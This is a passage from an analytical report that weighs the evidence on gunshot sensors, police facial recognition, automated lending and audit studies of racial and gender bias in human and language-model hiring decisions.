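The two groups may not lose and gain equally. Topper and Ferrazares found that police arrived 69 seconds later at medical emergencies, where ambulance crews sometimes have to wait for officers to make the scene safe. The University of Chicago's Crime Lab compared shootings on either side of district boundaries and found that victims died about 4 percentage points less often where there were sensors. It estimated that the sensors might save about 85 lives a year in the city. Two other results make that estimate look high. Connealy and colleagues found no fall in fatal shootings up to 2019, and a study by Anna Goldenberg and colleagues in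 Camden, New Jersey, found faster ambulances but no difference in deaths.

The response times and shooting counts in these studies also cannot show whether alerts led officers to stop, search or shoot more people who had done nothing wrong, which is the harm critics of the system worry about most. An alert sends officers to a street expecting to find someone with a gun. Brandon Johnson, Chicago's mayor, cited concerns that ShotSpotter had played a pivotal part in the police killing of 13-year-old Adam Toledo.

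### Different results in Detroit

Detroit's police installed gunshot sensors in some neighbourhoods in March 2021 and in others in October 2022. In *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology*, Davis and colleagues compared the earlier neighbourhoods with the later ones, which is sensible because the police had picked both groups for the same reason. With the sensors, violent crime fell by 6.5% and non-violent crime rose by 8.5%, though both estimates are only borderline significant. Gunshot-related calls for service rose by 322%, but police travel times did not change significantly.

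That does not necessarily conflict with the Chicago findings. Travel time starts when an officer sets off, and more than half of the delay in Chicago came earlier, while dispatchers looked for someone to send. But another team studying Detroit's first two years with the sensors also found no difference in response times. Two of its members, Tian An Wong and Divya Ramjee, described the results in The Conversation (2026). Residents' 911 calls about gunfire fell by 47% at first but returned to their old level after about a year. Of 5,853 alerts, 798 led police to a gun and two led to an arrest.

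The temporary fall in 911 calls could mislead anyone using them to measure gun crime. If residents stop calling because they assume the sensors have detected the shots, calls fall while the number of shootings stays the same. This could also explain why calls fell 22% in Kansas City with no change in crimes that had a confirmed victim.

### Switching the sensors off

Chicago let its ShotSpotter contract lapse in September 2024, which gave researchers a second natural experiment there. In May 2026 the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reported that police were responding 4.2 minutes faster to Priority 1 calls other than gunshots in beats (the small areas that patrol cars cover) that used to have sensors. The mayor, who had cancelled the contract, said the data proved him right.

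The 4.2-minute figure comes from a before-and-after comparison, and responses also became faster in beats that had never had sensors. The Justice Project gives two versions of the comparison, and difference-in-differences gives a smaller estimate for both.

| Improvement in average response time | Six months before the shutdown against six months after | First nine months of 2024 against the same months of 2025 |
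|---|---|---|
| Beats that had sensors | 4.22 minutes | 2.36 minutes |
| Other beats | 2.04 minutes | 1.10 minutes |
| Difference-in-differences | 2.18 minutes | 1.26 minutes |

Almost half of the headline figure reflects an improvement that also occurred in the rest of the city. The estimated effect of the shutdown is 2.18 minutes, which is correct only if response times would have improved equally in both sets of beats with the sensors still on.

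There is good reason to doubt that, because the six months before the shutdown were mostly spring and summer and the six months after were mostly autumn and winter, when Chicago's police receive fewer urgent calls. Comparing with the other beats removes the effect of the season only if the season affects both groups equally. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) argues that it does not, because calls fall further in winter in the high-crime areas that had sensors. Comparing the same months in two years avoids most of this problem, and still shows an advantage of 1.26 minutes for the beats that lost their sensors.

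SoundThinking has an obvious interest in the answer, but some of its objections are valid. Its chief executive, Ralph Clark, used the Justice Project's own data to calculate the monthly gap in response times between the two sets of beats, and published the results in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*. In June 2024 responses were 1.8 minutes slower in the beats with sensors. In July the gap disappeared, although the sensors were still on. It stayed small until November, but in December the beats that had lost their sensors were 2.5 minutes faster than the others. The gap changed by almost 2 minutes between June and July without any change of policy, which makes an estimate of 2.18 minutes much less convincing.

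Other objections from the company are weaker. Clark says that the beats without sensors are not a proper control group because they have less crime, but difference-in-differences requires similar trends, not similar levels. Clark also says that a comparison with the same months of the previous year would have shown almost no effect, but the Justice Project's figures for 2024 and 2025 show an effect of 1.26 minutes. The complaint that the analysis excludes gunshot calls is fair if the question is whether the city was right to drop the system, but excluding them is reasonable for measuring the delay to other callers.

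City Journal raises two further doubts. The first is that the city does not record response times reliably, which the missing arrival times in the rollout study also suggest. The second is that police receive 30,000 to 50,000 Priority 1 calls a month but only 2,000 to 3,000 alerts without a matching 911 call, which seems too few to slow responses to other calls by minutes. The second point is weaker than it seems because each alert occupied several officers, but it does make the smaller estimates more believable than the larger ones.

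In *Mayor says UChicago ShotSpotter study affirms contract cancellation was right call* (McDevitt, 2026), Rob Vargas, the sociologist who directs the Justice Project, says the study does not claim that the shutdown caused the change. In his view, it shows a lack of evidence for the warnings that responses would slow and crime would rise. His claim is more modest than the mayor's or the one on the project's own web page, which suggests that officers freed from alerts could turn to emergency calls.

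The crime figures are even weaker evidence. Violent crime in the beats that had sensors fell by 11.3% and homicide by 32.1% between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025. This rules out a surge in crime after the shutdown, but murder was falling across the United States, so the figures don't show whether crime would have fallen further with the sensors on.

Still, the findings from the rollout and the shutdown agree. Officers took nearly two minutes longer to arrive after the sensors were introduced, and between one and two minutes less after they were shut down. To explain both changes, some other cause would have had to slow the police in 2017 and 2018 in the districts that got sensors, then speed them up in the same places after 2024. Together, the two findings are better evidence than the shutdown figures alone, although both studies use the same city's patchy records.

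### Two studies of facial recognition

Police in different US cities adopted facial recognition at different times, so researchers can compare cities as well as districts. Two such studies have conflicting findings about race, though the criminologists Thaddeus Johnson and Natasha Johnson worked on both.

*Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,136 cities in 2016. Cities that use facial recognition differ from those that do not, so the researchers estimated how likely each city was to use it, given its recorded characteristics. They used these probabilities, called propensity scores, to make the two groups comparable. Arrest rates were higher for Black people and lower for White people in cities that used the technology than in cities that did not. These differences came mostly from arrests of adults.

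*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) reports a difference-in-differences analysis of 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Felony violence and homicide fell after cities adopted the technology, and the racial gap in arrests for violent offences did not widen. Thaddeus and Natasha Johnson have since argued, in an article reprinted by beSpacific, that facial recognition saves lives when police use it responsibly.

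The findings may conflict partly because the studies were designed differently. A study of a single year has no data on arrests before the police bought the software. If cities with wide racial gaps were more likely to buy it, and the recorded characteristics did not capture why, the old gap would look like an effect of the technology. The lower arrest rates for White people hint at this, because it is hard to see why a tool for identifying suspects would lead officers to arrest fewer of them. Difference-in-differences subtracts each city's starting point, which removes a gap that already existed.

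The later study has a different weakness. Cities may buy new equipment when violence is at its worst, and violence often falls after a peak whatever the police do. The researchers report that their tests support the common trends assumption, but these tests can miss a short spike in violence before a city buys the equipment.

Staggered adoption is also a problem because a standard regression partly compares cities that adopt late with cities that adopted early. If the effect is still growing in the early cities, they make a poor baseline, and the estimate can be too small or even have the wrong sign. The study does report larger falls in violence among early adopters. Topper and Ferrazares faced the same problem in Chicago and checked their results with a newer method that avoids such comparisons.

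The studies also measured different outcomes. The 2022 study looked at arrest rates in general, and the later one at arrests for violent offences. Both findings could be true if the racial gap widened for minor offences, where officers have more choice about whom to arrest. Jabri found such a split, with more arrests of Black people in traffic incidents but no similar increase for violent crime inside the boxes. The period matters too, since 2016 is one of the 24 years in the later study, and the software and the databases it searched changed a great deal over that time.

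Both studies also record only whether a city's police had facial recognition, not how much they used it. BridgeDetroit reports that after a legal settlement tightened the rules, Detroit's police ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* describes a nine-month period in New Orleans with 13 uses and no arrests. So few searches could not noticeably change a large city's arrest rate. If cities like these make up much of the sample, an effect in either direction probably comes from something else about the cities that adopt the technology, such as more money or other new equipment.

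Arrest rates are also a poor measure of wrongful arrests, the harm people most often fear from facial recognition, because a handful of them would barely change the total in a city that makes thousands of lawful arrests. Tests of the software's accuracy, such as those on police systems in Britain, measure how often it makes mistakes with different groups, but the harm also depends on what officers do with a match and whom they would have suspected without one.

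## Natural experiments and loan records in lending

Lenders keep fuller records than police forces. A mortgage file contains the applicant's income and debts, the software's recommendation and the lender's decision, and later records show whether the borrower paid. But researchers rarely see everything the lender saw, and a lender can defend almost any refusal as a judgement about risk, though one US programme removed that defence.

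### Loans without credit risk

In March 2020 Congress created the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), which lent about $800 billion to small businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic. The government set the terms, and private lenders processed the applications and earned a fee on each loan. A firm could borrow 2.5 times its monthly payroll and did not have to repay the money if it spent most of it on wages. The government guaranteed every loan in full, so lenders could not cite credit risk as a reason to refuse an applicant.

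*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) uses about 4.2 million of these loans to compare lenders. The automation it studied was software that took in applications, read payroll records and checked for fraud, which staff at many small banks did by hand. It did not include credit scoring. Most borrowers had not stated their race, so the researchers estimated it with a machine-learning model, mainly from the owner's name and the firm's location. In a test on borrowers who had stated their race, 84% of the owners whom the model classed as Black had described themselves as Black.

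Black-owned firms received 8.6% of the loans overall, but their share varied widely between lenders. The table leaves out credit unions and a few other small groups.

| Type of lender | Share of all loans | Share of the lender's loans that went to Black-owned firms |
|---|---|---|
| Small banks | 25.4% | 3.3% |
| Medium-sized banks | 24.3% | 4.1% |
| Large banks | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Four largest banks | 15.9% | 6.2% |
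| Fintech lenders | 17.4% | 26.5% |

Fintech lenders work online and automate nearly the whole process. They made less than a fifth of all the loans but more than half of the loans to Black-owned firms.

These shares do not measure the effect of automation, because the lenders also had different customers and joined the programme at different times. Black-owned firms were 40 percentage points more likely than other firms to have borrowed from a fintech lender. The difference fell to 12 points when Howell and colleagues compared firms in the same postcode and industry that received loans of similar size in the same week.

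### Twenty banks that automated

Better evidence comes from 20 small and medium-sized banks that automated partway through the programme, often by handing the processing to an outside software company. On average, the share of their loans going to Black-owned firms rose from 4.4% before the change to 12.0% afterwards. The share was rising at other lenders too, so Howell and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare these banks with nearly 4,000 that did not automate. The two groups had followed similar trends in the months before the change. They estimated that automation raised the share by 6.0 percentage points, or by 4.3 points after adjusting for loan size, location and type of firm. Even the smaller increase nearly doubles the original share.

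The public records cover only firms that received a loan, so they cannot show whether the 20 banks received more applications from Black-owned firms or approved a larger share of them. Customers saw the same website as before, which makes a surge in applications less likely. But a bank that could process more loans may have begun to accept new customers.

The share of loans going to White-owned firms fell by 6.0 percentage points, but the number of these firms that got loans did not necessarily fall. The programme's money ran out in the first two weeks, when a loan to one firm could leave another with nothing. Most of the 20 banks automated after Congress had added funds, and the software let them process more applications, so automation probably left few White-owned firms without loans they would otherwise have received.

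### Smaller loans, wider reach and less discretion

Howell and colleagues think automation worked partly by making small loans worth processing. The average loan was about $24,000 for a Black-owned firm and $110,000 for a White-owned firm. At a fee of 5%, the lender earned roughly $1,200 on the smaller loan and $5,500 on the larger, so a bank with too few staff had reason to process the larger one first. Online lending also reached neighbourhoods with few bank branches. Nearly a third of the effect at the 20 banks disappeared once the researchers compared loans of similar size in the same places, which suggests these two explanations account for part of it.

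Automation also took some decisions away from staff, such as whose application to process first. If prejudice influenced those decisions, automation should have made more difference where prejudice was stronger. Howell and colleagues used six local measures of racial animus, including racially charged Google searches, tests of implicit bias and residential segregation. Where implicit bias was one standard deviation higher, the effect of automation was about 20% larger. The effect was also larger where the other five measures were higher, although two of the six results were not statistically significant. This evidence is indirect, because a county's average attitudes are not those of its loan officers, and segregation is only a rough sign of prejudice.

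More direct evidence comes from Lendio, an online marketplace that forwarded applications to lenders. Its choice of lender was close to random after accounting for loan size, location and the lenders' capacity, and applicants had no say in it. When Lendio sent applications only to fintech lenders, Black-owned firms were as likely as similar firms to get a loan from those lenders. When it sent applications only to conventional lenders, Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get a loan from those lenders. They were also 5.8 percentage points more likely to end up with no PPP loan from any lender, so other lenders did not make up for the refusals.

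However, a lender can close the gap between two groups and still turn away more people from both. Fintech lenders funded 23.9% of the applications that went only to them, compared with 31.6% for conventional lenders. These rates are not a fair comparison, because the fintech lenders received requests for smaller loans.

One of the five authors works for Ocrolus, which processes documents for lenders and supplied some of the data. Howell is an unpaid contractor there. These ties do not affect the Lendio comparison, which uses another company's data.

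### Applications or approvals

In *Applications or Approvals*, a New York Fed staff report, Chernenko, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion about where automation helps. They used the Federal Reserve's 2020 survey of more than 15,000 small businesses, which asked whether each firm had applied for a PPP loan, where it had applied and whether it had received one. Owners reported their own race. The table compares Black-owned firms with similar White-owned firms.

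| Outcome | Difference for Black-owned firms (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Received a PPP loan | −8.9 |
| Applied for one | −4.9 |
| Applied to a bank, among applicants | −9.9 |
| Applied to a fintech lender, among applicants | +7.8 |
| Received a loan from a bank, among those who applied to one | −7.4 |
| Received a loan from a fintech lender, among those who applied to one | −8.4 |

Black-owned firms borrowed more from fintech lenders because they applied to them more, and the racial gap in approvals was about the same as at banks. Chernenko and colleagues conclude that if automation reduced racial disparities, it did so by attracting applications. Among firms that had not applied, Black owners were more likely than White owners to say that they had found the process too confusing, missed the deadline or not known about the programme. They were less likely to say they did not need the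 money.

The two studies can both be right because they cover different applicants. Lendio checked that each application was complete before sending it to a lender. The survey includes everyone who applied, even firms that could not produce the right documents. The head of Fundera, another online marketplace, said about three quarters of the applications it processed needed some correction. Loan officers can help with corrections, but fintech lenders had few staff who could. Black-owned firms also had less outside help. In 2021, 42% of those with employees said they took business problems to paid professionals such as accountants, compared with 64% of White-owned firms.

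Suppose 100 White-owned and 100 Black-owned firms apply for loans, all of them eligible. We can compare a bank where loan officers help with paperwork to an automated lender that offers no help.

| | Bank: White-owned | Bank: Black-owned | Automated: White-owned | Automated: Black-owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that apply with incomplete files | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Files that an officer helps to complete | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
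| Complete files that the lender refuses | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Firms that receive a loan | 95 | 85 | 90 | 80 |

Among applicants with complete files, only the bank discriminates, as Howell and colleagues found in the Lendio data. Among all applicants, the gap is 10 points at both lenders, much as in the survey. The automated lender does not refuse the 5 Black-owned firms that the bank would have refused out of prejudice, but it newly harms the 10 whose files an officer would have helped to complete, so the disparity now comes from the paperwork rather than the officer's decision.

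The example leaves out firms that would never have approached a bank. If an easier online form persuades 10 more Black-owned firms to apply and 8 of them get a loan, the automated lender has spared those 8 as well, but this would not be visible in the approval rates. Neither study can count such firms. Howell and colleagues cite research by Sergey Chernenko and David Scharfstein, who found that fintech loans only partly made up for the bank loans that minority-owned restaurants did not get.

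The survey cannot distinguish a refusal from an application that the owner withdrew or that nobody answered. Few firms in it applied to fintech lenders, so the 8.4-point gap is imprecise. Its results on prejudice, however, support Howell and colleagues. The gap in bank approvals was 15 points in counties where White residents' explicit bias was one standard deviation above average, and there was no gap in counties one standard deviation below average. At fintech lenders, the gap was no larger in the more biased counties.

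The PPP was also an unusual market. Banks had far more applications than they could process, so a bank that passed over a Black applicant could earn the same fee from the next firm in the queue. In ordinary lending it would lose business, which may discourage discrimination. But small banks normally deal with more of their customers in person, which gives staff more opportunity to act on prejudice. Howell and colleagues expect automation to have a similar effect in other markets, though not necessarily of the same size.

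### The price of a mortgage

A lender that approves a loan can still charge too much for it. To measure this, researchers can compare borrowers whose credit risk costs the lender the same amount, using loans bought by the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The companies guarantee these loans against default and charge the lender a fee for the risk, based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The lender pays the same fee for two borrowers in the same category, whatever else it believes about them, so if one pays a higher interest rate, credit risk cannot be the reason.

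Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* and found that lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers 7.9 basis points more interest than equivalent borrowers on home purchase loans, and 3.6 more on refinancing loans. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 7.9 basis points on a $300,000 loan is about $237 in the first year. Black and Latino borrowers together paid $765 million a year in extra interest.

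The published version of the study, from 2022, puts that total lower, at over $450 million a year, and is less favourable to fintech lenders. In the working paper, Bartlett and colleagues had reported smaller unexplained gaps at technology-heavy lenders, and a decline in the gaps as algorithmic lending grew. In the published version, they found similar gaps at fintech and other lenders on loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guaranteed. Fintech lenders had smaller gaps only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that serves many borrowers with small down payments. These were loans issued from 2009 to 2015 and refinancing loans from 2018 and 2019.

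Lending software that has no data on applicants' race can still charge one group more. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that pricing algorithms may charge more where there is little competition, or may identify borrowers who are unlikely to compare offers. If Black and Latino borrowers more often live in such places or have less time to shop around, they pay more. US courts accept only creditworthiness as a justification for such price differences, so Bartlett and colleagues count them as discrimination.

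Comparing fintech lenders with other lenders is a rough guide to what algorithms add, because borrowers choose their lender and conventional lenders also use software. According to NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, 45% of the largest US mortgage lenders offered loans online or through an app. Similar gaps at both kinds of lender could mean that algorithms discriminate as much as people, or that both set prices in much the same way.

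In the 2019 working paper, Bartlett and colleagues also estimated that lenders rejected between 0.74 and 1.3 million minority applications because of discrimination from 2009 to 2015, and that fintech lenders did not discriminate in approvals. If the findings on approvals and prices are both right, an applicant who switched to a fintech lender would avoid an unfair refusal but still pay too much, so the harm would partly move from approval to price. The approval finding is the weaker of the two because, as Bhutta and colleagues point out, the comparison does not account for applicants' credit scores and other important risk factors.

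By 2018 and 2019, the price gap seems to have been small. Using confidential records, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained differences in interest rates of 1 basis point for Black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers, or $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan. Black borrowers also paid about $40 more in upfront fees, and Hispanic borrowers about $80 more. Both charges matter because borrowers can often pay more upfront in return for a lower rate.

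### Underwriting software as a yardstick

In the same study, Bhutta and colleagues compared the human decisions on mortgage applications with the software's race-blind recommendations. A lender that refuses Black applicants more often than White applicants with the same recommendation and recorded risk factors may be treating them differently because of race, or it may have seen a difference between the applicants that the researchers could not see.

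As described earlier, a gap of about 2 percentage points remained for Black applicants. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, it was about 1 point.

The software helps test whether these remaining gaps reflect discrimination. When Bhutta and colleagues compared applicants with the same recorded risk factors, the software still gave minority applicants fewer favourable recommendations. It could not have reacted to their race, so it must have reacted to something missing from the researchers' records, such as the savings an applicant would have left after buying the house. Human underwriters saw the same information, and it probably explains some of their refusals too.

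Bhutta and colleagues also measured how strict each lender was by how often it refused White applicants with given characteristics. The strictest lenders had the largest unexplained gaps, and the most lenient had almost none. Borrowers at strict lenders also had fewer repayment problems than their recorded characteristics would predict. These results fit the idea that strict lenders set higher standards on factors missing from the records, and that minority applicants more often fell short of those standards. The evidence is not conclusive, because strict lenders also have more borderline cases, where an underwriter's prejudice can more easily affect the decision.

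Unlike the PPP studies, this one found no clear sign that the unexplained gap was larger in areas with more racial animus or smaller at fintech lenders. One likely reason is that regulators watch mortgage lending closely. Another is that software already assessed most applications at every kind of lender, so fintech lenders had less human discretion to remove.

The paperwork problem also appears in mortgages. When lenders gave reasons for the unexplained refusals, they often cited an incomplete application or information they could not verify. Bhutta and colleagues cite a study by Frame and colleagues, who found that minority applicants were more likely to complete an application when they had a minority loan officer.

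### What a race-blind yardstick measures

The software's recommendation is a good benchmark for testing whether lenders treat applicants differently because of race, but a poor one for judging whether the outcome is fair, because credit reports and other inputs can reflect earlier discrimination. If a lender refused a Black family a mortgage in 1965, their grandchildren may have inherited less. They would then make a smaller down payment, and the software would correctly record a larger loan relative to the value of the house. Discrimination at work can also lower an applicant's income.

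The yardstick also doesn't measure what the software adds. By the figures given earlier, the gap between Black and White applicants was 9 points in the software's recommendations and 10 points in the lenders' refusals, so human underwriters widened it by about a point overall, partly through the stricter standards known as overlays. What the software adds depends on how underwriters would have decided without any recommendation, which no record shows because almost every file passes through the software first.

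Overlays can cause harm even if lenders apply them equally. Suppose a loan programme accepts a credit score of 600 but a lender requires 640. Black applicants have lower scores on average, so the rule will exclude a larger share of them. Bhutta and colleagues question whether lenders can fully justify such rules when the government carries most of the credit risk. In these cases, following the software's recommendation would reduce refusals.

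### Better predictions, unequal gains

A better model can change who gets a loan even if the inputs stay the same. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tarun Ramadorai and Ansgar Walther used US mortgage records to compare traditional statistical models with machine learning, which can find combinations of risk factors that a simpler formula misses. Machine learning predicted default better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from it.

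Suppose 300 people apply for loans, and the old formula gives each of them a 10% risk of default. The new model uses the same files but separates people with a 5% risk from people with a 20% risk, and both estimates are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Risk under the old formula | 10% | 10% |
| Applicants with a 5% risk under the new model | 150 | 50 |
| Applicants with a 20% risk under the new model | 50 | 50 |
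| Average risk under the new model | 8.75% | 12.5% |

If the lender approves everyone and sets the interest rate by risk, three quarters of group A pay less than before, but only half of group B do. The groups used to pay the same rate and now pay different rates on average, although the model never used group membership and made no mistakes.

The effect on approvals depends on the lender's cut-off. A lender that accepts any risk up to 12% would have approved all 300 people under the old formula, and now refuses 100 of them. Group B loses half its loans and group A loses a quarter. About 80 of the 100 would have repaid, so most of these refusals are new harms.

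A lender with a cut-off of 8% would have refused everyone under the old formula but approves 200 people under the new model. Group B gains 50 loans, while the gap in approval rates between the groups rises from zero to 25 points. Nobody loses a loan, but anyone who judged the new model by the gap alone would count this as harm.

Real applicants are spread over many risk levels, so both effects can occur at once. In Fuster and his co-authors' model of the credit market, machine learning widened the differences in interest rates between groups. Bhutta and colleagues cite the same study as finding that more sophisticated models could slightly reduce the gap in refusals. Taken together, this is another case where some of the disparity moves, here from approval to price.

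Machine learning can also produce unequal results by inferring group membership from other information. Suppose group B defaults more often for reasons that are not in the file. A flexible model may associate a certain mix of income, postcode and loan type with default, when that mix mainly identifies members of group B. Reliable members of the group would then pay more because others in it default. Fuster and his co-authors attributed most of the change in their results to the model's greater flexibility in measuring risk rather than to this kind of inference.

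These results come from simulations on real loan records, so they depend on how the researchers assume lenders would set prices and cut-offs. The records also include only people whom lenders had approved, which is the selective labels problem again.

### An automated lender without a human comparison

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses records of 79,251 personal loans that a large US fintech platform made in 2019, including all the information the platform's machine-learning model used. The platform approves and prices loans without human involvement. The paper begins with the shift from loan officers to algorithms, but it compares only groups of borrowers at this platform, so it does not measure what changed when algorithms replaced people.

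Coots and colleagues tested the platform's interest rates by comparing the returns on loans to different groups. If a lender judges risk correctly and sets rates to match, those returns should be similar. A group whose loans earn more is probably paying too much for its risk. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women earned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. By this test, the platform undercharged Black borrowers and overcharged women.

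A risk-averse lender might accept lower returns from safer borrowers, which could produce the same pattern. But Black borrowers and men defaulted more often, and the platform aimed for higher returns from them. The researchers also found that differences in how people accepted or rejected offers did not explain the results.

The most likely cause is inaccurate risk estimates. The platform did not share its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same information, without race or gender. Their model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The platform's prices showed the same pattern. Among borrowers with the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

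Giving the model race and gender corrected the errors. With this change, approvals would fall by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and rise by 1.5 points for women, and the average interest rate for Black borrowers would rise by 0.8 points. US fair lending law forbids lenders from using race and gender in this way. The law was written with loan officers in mind. Hiding an applicant's race from an officer removes an opportunity for prejudice, but hiding it from a model does not guarantee accurate estimates for each group. Here, the errors also happened to favour a group that lenders have historically treated badly.

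The researchers estimated race and gender from names and addresses, so they may have understated the differences between groups. A profit test also does not measure discrimination in refusals, so a lender that turned away some minority applicants at random and charged the rest correctly would pass it.

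## Audit studies of human and AI decision-makers

Loan records rarely contain two applicants who are alike in everything except race, so researchers must adjust for other differences and cannot be sure they have found them all. An audit study avoids this problem by using invented applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name, and comparing the responses. Researchers first used the method on human employers and now also use it on language models.

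### Made-up applicants and real employers

According to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 fictitious resumes in response to 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers between July 2001 and May 2002. They randomly gave each resume a White-sounding or African American-sounding name. Their 2004 paper, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, reported that resumes with White names received 50% more callbacks. According to NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, applicants with White names had to send about 10 resumes to get one callback, while applicants with African American names had to send about 15.

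Because the names were assigned at random, employers' reactions to them are the only plausible explanation for the gap. The study could not show whether employers disliked Black applicants or assumed they would be less productive, but treating applicants differently for either reason is discrimination.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs per firm, each in a different county, and sent most jobs eight applications in four pairs. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Age, sex and work history varied at random. The researchers recorded whether the firm tried to contact each applicant within 30 days.

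Firms contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjustment for small chance differences between the two groups, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the contact rate for Black names.

Discrimination varied widely between employers. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and Kline and colleagues identified, with high confidence, 23 firms as discriminating. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. An AI tool that replaces recruiters at one of the 23 firms therefore has a very different baseline from one that replaces them at a firm with no gap.

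These figures are not a purely human baseline either. Outside companies ran the hiring websites of 83 of the 108 firms, and such companies often advertise automated screening. Kline and colleagues doubt that the software explains much, because the racial gap differed little from one website provider to another. The standard deviation was 0.6 points between providers and 1.9 between firms, so the provider accounts for about 10% of the variation. (The paper says 0.1%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.)

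### One-word answers from fourteen language models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated this design with language models in place of employers. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs, sampled to match the mix of firms in the earlier study, and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in their names. This made 24,024 pairs for each of 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026.

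Gao and colleagues prompted the model to act as a hiring manager screening a job application. They gave it the firm, job title, location and date, followed by one candidate's profile, and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to invite the candidate to a phone screen. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero so that the same prompt should always get the same answer.

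When both candidates in a pair get the same answer, the pair contributes nothing to the gap. The evidence comes from discordant pairs, in which one candidate gets a yes and the other a no. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate gets a yes, and c the number in which only the Black-named candidate does. If race made no difference, b and c should be about equal. McNemar's test measures how far apart they are:

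χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5, the oldest model, b was 953 and c was 443, so the statistic is about 186. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. The table shows six of the models, with positive gaps favouring White or male candidates and negative gaps favouring Black or female ones.

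| Model | Yes answers | Only White candidate gets a yes | Only Black candidate gets a yes | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
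| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap.

The gender test ran 48,048 pairs on each of 13 models. Ten models favoured women, two showed no gap, and only GPT-3.5 favoured men. The preference for women is a new disparity, because the employers showed no gender gap on average.

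GPT-3.5's racial gap matched the human gap in percentage points. Gao and colleagues say it was larger because they cite a gap of 1.6 points within employers from the earlier study. That study's main estimates are between 1.9 and 2.1 points, depending on the adjustments and on how much weight each firm gets. Comparing applicants within the same employer should hardly change these estimates, since nearly every job received equal numbers of Black and White names. The relative difference in rejections was much larger for GPT-3.5, because it accepted 91% of candidates. It rejected Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than White-named ones, while the employers passed over Black names only about 3% more often.

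Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models. They suggest that developers' later training to remove bias first pushed the models too far the other way and then towards neutrality. This is plausible, but their evidence for the older generation comes from a single model.

A model with a racial gap near zero can also make arbitrary decisions. GPT-oss-120b had almost no gap, yet it gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs. It accepted only about 3,100 of the White-named candidates, and for 1,382 of them, more than two fifths, it rejected the identical candidate with a Black name. Race may not be the reason, because any change to the text might change a close decision. To test this, researchers would need pairs with two names of the same race, or nameless controls like those in *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI resume screening.

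*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an older audit in which a model scored about 361,000 fictitious resumes for 20 kinds of job. The researchers drew each resume's work experience, education and skills at random from real resumes, then assigned a name that signalled a Black woman, a White woman, a Black man or a White man. Random assignment makes the four groups alike on average, although individual resumes may differ. This adds noise but covers a wider range of candidates than identical pairs do. The four groups also let the researchers measure race and gender together. The model gave women higher scores and Black men lower scores than similar White men, a pattern that averaging over men and women would have hidden.

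### Changing the neighbourhood instead of the name

In lending, the audit by Agarwal and colleagues found much larger gaps, all against minority applicants. It tested the four small open models described earlier on 8,373 pairs of applications. The applications in each pair differed only in the minority share of the population in the applicant's census tract (a small area defined by the US census) and the tract's income relative to the metropolitan area.

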